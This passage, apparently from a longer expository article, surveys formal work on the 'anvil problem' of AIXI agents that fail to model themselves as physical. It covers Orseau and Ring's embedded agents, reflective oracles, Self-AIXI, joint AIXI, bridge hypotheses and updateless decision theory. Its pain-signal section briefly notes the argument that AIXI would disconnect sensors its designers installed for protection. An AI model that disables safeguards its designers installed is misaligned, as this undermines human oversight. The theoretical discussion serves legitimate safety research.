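A fixed rule must break ties between equally good actions, so that the recalculation has only one answer. The corruption must also be computable, or *μ*_f would not be among AIXI's hypotheses. If the robot can see which actions it carried out, as in a mirror, a corollary extends the match to complete histories, including actions.

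Both sides of the equality can be small, so the variant can do badly wherever AIXI would. The theorem also covers only damage to actions. The variant must remember its percepts accurately and recalculate correctly, so the theorem wouldn't cover a drug or a blow that scrambled its memory.

Wyeth's argument about the anvil goes further than the theorem. Before giving AIXI powerful limbs, engineers would let it learn about the outside world and would tamper with its hardware in harmless ways. Since the tampering obeys the laws of physics, AIXI would give more weight to programs that combine those laws with an account of how the hardware affects AIXI's actions. These programs would predict that crushing the hardware corrupts every later action and possibly keeps the reward at 0 forever. AIXI would then avoid the anvil, although it still could not believe that the hardware produces its choices.

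This last step is informal, because nobody has proved that these programs would come to outweigh their rivals. One rival treats each electrode as a special case, irrelevant to anvils. In another, AIXI's choices have no effect because the physics of the machine already determines how the arm moves. Wyeth answers that this physics would be very hard to predict in detail, while AIXI knows its recalculated choices exactly. The hypothesis that its choices move the arm should therefore predict better whenever nobody is tampering.

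The argument also assumes the robot runs a very good approximation of AIXI. A machine that gained computing power might recalculate its earlier choices, get different answers and treat its own past errors as tampering. Wyeth thinks some approximations might then seek more computing power to reduce the apparent corruption, but has not been able to prove it.

### The role of pain

Hutter doubts that the anvil problem matters in practice. As Wyeth reports in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching itself act, just as people see their own hands when they write. He also points out that people believed in immaterial souls for much of history and mostly got along fine.

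Commenters on Wyeth's argument objected that the people who survived with mistaken beliefs about their minds also felt pain. Some people who cannot feel pain jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on injured feet until the sores turn septic. The human example therefore doesn't show that an agent with such mistaken beliefs can survive without a built-in warning system.

Wyeth replied that designers can give AIXI pain signals by fitting the robot with sensors that lower the reward when its body is at risk. Nobody has to explain to AIXI what its body is, because it can receive these signals long before it knows what they mean and learn to avoid whatever causes them. Wyeth thinks adding such signals is wise, though perhaps not necessary for an agent that has already learned enough to protect its hardware.

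Pain sensors solve one of Bensinger's problems with training, because they keep working when no trainers are present. But they detect only the kinds of damage their designers thought of, and Bensinger's argument about the reward channel suggests that AIXI would disconnect them if it could. When a commenter on his dialogue proposed using pain, he replied that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving, and that an AI with AIXI's blind spot would need a lot of ad hoc supervision.

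Wyeth later called an earlier claim to have rebutted nearly all criticisms of AIXI a drastic overstatement, and now considers many of those criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough. Wyeth still expects a small modification of AIXI to solve, or at least patch, the problems of having a physical body. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter consider more direct changes, such as making the agent try to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

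## Agents defined as part of the world they act in

Two years before Bensinger wrote about the anvil, the computer scientists Orseau and Ring warned in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent may behave in highly risky ways if it doesn't recognize that outside events could alter its computer or memory. They worked step by step towards a definition in which the agent's program is an object in the world like any other, rather than trying to repair AIXI.

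### Letting the environment overwrite the agent

Orseau and Ring begin with an agent that can rewrite its own program, which nothing else can change. At each step it outputs an action and the policy, or program for choosing actions, that it will run at the next step. The new policy may be identical to the old one, or it may be a copy with the latest observation added, which is how the agent remembers. Every policy has to fit into a fixed number of bits and finish within a fixed number of computing steps, or a default output takes its place. The best agent of this kind chooses good actions and good successor policies.

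A "space-embedded" agent lacks this protection. It proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy that the agent will run, which may be the proposed one, an engineer's upgrade or noise. The agent doesn't need separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write its memory directly.

Suppose a robot's current program earns 0.8 units of utility per step and a program of pure noise would earn 0.1. The robot can stand in an empty corner, where its program survives the next step with probability 0.99, or under a loose anvil, where it survives with probability 0.1. Either the surviving program or the noise that replaces it then runs for ten steps. The expected utility is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 1 = 7.93 in the corner and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 under the anvil. AIXI cannot make this comparison, because its formula has no term for a later cycle in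 which random noise determines the action.

Orseau and Ring had partly taken this step in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), where the environment could read and modify the agent's source code. In a 2012 companion paper, the environment could do the same to the agent's memory of its past. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that agents generally seem to have difficulty noticing such changes to their memory.

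Exposing an agent's program to the environment also means that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that checks for its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

### Letting the environment run the agent

The space-embedded agent still relies on an outside computer, which delivers the result of any calculation at once, no matter how long the calculation is. In the last step, Orseau and Ring remove this computer. The environment itself runs the "space-time-embedded" agent, so the laws of the environment determine how much computing the agent gets. The agent's proposal and the environment's reply merge into a single process, in which the contents of the agent's memory at one step lead to its contents at the next. The best agent is then

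$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π₁ is what the programmers load into the agent's memory at the start, including its program. The set Π with the superscript *l̃* contains every possible starting content of at most *l̃* bits, and π* is the best of these.
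- π_t is the content of the memory at step *t*. The history π_{<t} lists the contents at all earlier steps, and π_{1:t} also includes step *t*. The set Π has no length limit, because the agent may grow once it is running.
- ρ is the environment, or the designers' best estimate of it. It gives the probability of each possible next content, given the history.
- *u* is the utility, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the history. It replaces AIXI's reward.
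- γ_t is the weight of step *t*. The weights of all steps add up to 1.
- *V* is the expected weighted utility of everything still to come.

The value of a history is an average over everything the memory might contain next. Each possibility contributes its utility at that step plus the value of what follows. The limit *l̃* is needed because the best starting program might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret it as the largest number of bits the programmers are willing to use.

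AIXI's formula has a "max" for every remaining cycle. This definition has only one, which is applied to the choice of what the programmers load before the agent starts running. After that, ρ determines everything, including the agent's decisions. The sum therefore covers futures in which the agent's memory is crushed in the same way as those in which it still works.

### A heart among the gliders

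Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each live or dead, in which a fixed rule determines every cell's next state from its neighbors. The programmers set the cells in one square, which is the agent's starting state. The cells outside it can be in any state. Part of the square contains a pattern called the heart, and the utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

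Suppose that each of the next ten steps has a weight of 1/10 and later steps have none. The programmers compare three starting squares:

| Starting square | What happens to the heart | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Heart alone | a glider destroys it with probability 0.1 per step | 0.59 |
| Heart behind a barrier that absorbs most gliders | a glider destroys it with probability 0.02 per step | 0.90 |
| Heart with a device that fires a glider at it | the glider destroys it at the fourth step | at most 0.3 |

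The third square is equivalent to an agent that drops an anvil on its own head. After the glider hits, the automaton updates its cells as before, ρ still gives the probability of each next pattern, and the utility is 0 because the heart is gone. The square scores badly without halting programs, a death percept or a special symbol, because a dead agent is just another arrangement of cells.

Survival matters here only because the utility depends on the heart. Orseau and Ring mention another possible utility, the number of live cells in the whole grid. The best starting square might then fill the grid and destroy itself in the process. The example also doesn't require the agent to understand anything, since with few bits the best square may be little more than a wall. With enough bits, it may have to learn about its surroundings and react intelligently.

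### How much the definition explains

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the definition of a space-time-embedded agent seems to capture every problem of being part of the world. But they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because they think it makes too few assumptions.

Orseau answered similar complaints in the interview. One was that the framework is too general. He conceded that it can also describe a stone, which ignores its inputs and always outputs the same thing, but he argued that the real world is like that too. An artificial agent might copy itself and spread over many computers, and it would then be hard to say where it begins and ends. Another complaint was that the framework is too difficult, and he replied that the difficulty comes from the real world.

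These answers justify the definition as a description, but they address only part of the criticism. The definition ranks starting programs without explaining how the best one works, and Orseau and Ring prove nothing about what it would learn. They write that the best agent will deal with self-reference to whatever extent is optimal for its environment. They also admit that people know far too little about ρ, which stands for the universe. If the designers' ρ wrongly gave a high probability to great utility under an anvil, the program with the highest value might well seek out an anvil.

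Orseau also argued that the objection to traditional agents has limits. If the robot's body is part of the environment but its brain is not, the agent can still predict that an anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs and leave it unable to observe or act. He considered the traditional framework quite safe as long as the brain is unbreakable, does not age, and is immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. Otherwise, the agent may not compute the way it assumes it will.

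### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

Other researchers have kept AIXI's method of learning and changed what it can learn about. One obstacle is that AIXI's hypotheses don't include any world that contains AIXI. Each hypothesis is an environment whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that rise towards the true values. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute. To choose between two levers, AIXI must compare their expected rewards. A program that has only rising estimates of both can't determine which is higher, because the lower estimate may later overtake the other.

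AIXI's guarantees of accurate prediction assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth". The assumption fails if the environment contains a second AIXI. Bensinger concluded in *The Problem with AIXI* that two identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other.

Adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes why, using two players who try to predict each other. If one player adds the other's strategy to its hypotheses, its own best strategy may change. The other player must then add that new strategy, which may change its own best strategy, and so on.

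In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a way to close this loop. They used an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will halt. An ordinary oracle leaves the same gap, because questions about machines that use it require a stronger oracle. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use that same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number *q*.

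The oracle avoids a paradox by answering at random when the probability in a query is exactly the threshold *q*. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, so neither answer is wrong.

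Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with access to a reflective oracle. It can itself run on such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. An ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle more and more closely, which suggests a way to approximate the agent too. Wyeth and Hutter see the approach's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

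Reflective AIXI could exactly model another agent running the same algorithm, including what an anvil would do to that agent. But Meulemans and colleagues still classify it as "decoupled", meaning that it treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. It therefore plans as if no anvil could affect its own choices.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own future behavior and picks the action that looks best given that prediction. The prediction replaces the later "max" signs in AIXI's formula. In principle, Self-AIXI could predict that it will act at random after a blow to the head, since its hypotheses about itself may include one in which it does. But it would have no experience of such a lapse, and a hypothesis that includes a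 lapse is likely to be longer than a hypothesis that doesn't.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define and analyze, combines them. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates the whole history, actions and percepts alike. Joint AIXI predicts the next percept *e* after a history *h* and an action *a* by

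$$\xi(e \mid h a) = \frac{\xi(h a e)}{\xi(h a)}$$

where ξ is the Solomonoff mixture of all these programs. Because the programs also predict actions, an action becomes evidence about the world. Suppose that joint AIXI gives equal weight to two programs. In one its processor is healthy, and it reaches for an anvil with probability 0.1. In the other the processor is faulty, and it does so with probability 0.9. If it considers reaching for the anvil, the odds shift to nine to one in favor of the fault. The odds would not move in ordinary AIXI, which treats its actions as given.

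This change has a drawback, which Wyeth and Hutter show with a simple environment. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. AIXI learns this easily. If the program that copies the action has a weight of 1/16, the total probability AIXI assigns to the correct rewards never falls below 1/16, because that program is never wrong. Joint AIXI's programs must also predict the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero, and it never becomes permanently confident that the environment will copy the next digit.

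With Solomonoff normalization, which rescales the probabilities, the probability assigned to the correct next percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The failure in the copying environment depends on an adversary choosing a sequence of actions that no program can compute. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence. The best policy there is to output 1 every time, which is one of the simplest possible sequences. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. Even if it did, its plans would still contain a "max" for every later cycle, so it could believe that its processor is faulty and still plan as though it will choose perfectly.

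### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues, who include Hutter, also use programs that generate both actions and percepts, which they call universes. The agents avoid joint AIXI's difficulty because their hypotheses include their own behavior. One version uses a reflective oracle, and another uses a new reflective universal inductor, which can make predictions about programs that use it. As these agents gain experience, their predictions of what they will do and see converge to the true probabilities.

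The paper is mainly about cooperation. An agent that recognizes a close copy of itself can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior always links an agent to its environment to some degree, and that universes with similar agents tend to have shorter descriptions. This partly answers Bensinger's objection that AIXI cannot think of itself as one mind among many.

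Some of the agents that Meulemans and colleagues define plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on a forecast of their own behavior after that. Such an agent can rate an action lower if it expects the action to impair its judgment. But Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, with an unlucky choice of universal computer, agents with a fixed planning range may never settle on the best policy. This result covers Self-AIXI, which looks one step ahead.

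A universe may also stop before the agent's next action, as well as before its next percept. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. An anvil would destroy the agent but leave the laboratory in place, so this interpretation doesn't quite fit. Bensinger had made the same point about AIXI, saying that its halting programs describe the end of everything rather than a world without AIXI.

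In an appendix, Meulemans and colleagues say that their goals for a theory of embedded agents do not cover changes to an agent's policy, whether made by the agent or by its environment. Such changes are the case that matters most for the anvil problem. Orseau and Ring's definition covers both kinds of change but has no comparable theorems about learning.

### Bridge hypotheses

AIXI fixes the link between the agent's experience and the world by treating a percept as whatever the environment program prints. Bensinger calls this fixed link a "bridge axiom" and proposes replacing it with bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to the agent's own experiences and computations. Each hypothesis would combine a universe with a bridge to the agent, and the agent would look for one where both are simple. It would ask what kind of universe contains things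 like it, rather than what kind would send it these percepts.

Suppose a robot doesn't know which of two boxes does its thinking and considers them equally likely. An engineer cools the left box three times, and each time the robot takes longer to solve a puzzle. If the probability of a delay is 0.9 when the cooled box does the thinking and 0.1 when it doesn't, the odds are now 729 to 1 in favor of the left box. The robot can then predict that crushing the left box would end its thinking, even though nobody has crushed it before.

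AIXI's programs can already contain part of such a bridge, a rule for reading percepts off one of the robot's registers. Bridge hypotheses would also identify the part of the simulated world that chooses AIXI's actions.

Bensinger admits that the proposal is still informal. When Xia asks whether it might be even more flawed than AIXI, he calls this a completely reasonable worry. He expects that something better exists because humans do not drop anvils on their own heads.

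### Does updateless decision theory already solve the problem?

Wei Dai told Bensinger in 2014 that Bensinger might be writing at length about a problem that had already been solved. Dai had proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. In this theory, a decision is the output of an algorithm that may run in many places. The agent has fixed preferences about how various universes turn out. It chooses the mapping from inputs to outputs that has the best consequences across all of these universes, without first using its observations to work out which one it is in.

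Dai compared a decision to a mathematical fact. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no physical computer will ever find a counterexample to it. Similarly, the output of the agent's algorithm has consequences wherever a machine runs that algorithm. The agent can consider what would follow if its algorithm gave a particular output, and Dai saw no need for special bridge hypotheses.

Another participant applied this to the anvil. The agent would search its models of the world for structures that depend on its output and see that the anvil would destroy one of them. Unless it had very strange preferences, it would then choose a different action.

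Yudkowsky replied that the theory might deal with one aspect of the problem. The theory does not specify how probable each universe is, how to find the processes in a universe that are equivalent to the agent, or how an agent made of parts should modify itself. The anvil argument depends on finding these processes, because the agent must recognize that the machine under the anvil runs its algorithm. The argument also requires working out what would happen if a fixed algorithm gave a different output. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues still described this kind of reasoning as mathematically undefined, in a discussion of the related functional decision theory.

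Dai agreed that how to assign probabilities to universes was still an open question. But he thought that reducing one problem to another that researchers must solve anyway counts as solving the first. Bensinger answered that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or yields an important insight.

They also disagreed about whether the agent needs a fixed boundary. Dai suggested that a preprocessor could turn the sensor data into a standard digital format for the algorithm, and asked why anyone would need to do without such a boundary. Yudkowsky replied that if someone adds a new sensor, the mapping from inputs to outputs has no place for the new data, whereas an agent with bridge hypotheses might learn to treat any event in its memory as an observation. He acknowledged that the two approaches might be combined, if agents could reliably build successors with new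 sensors.
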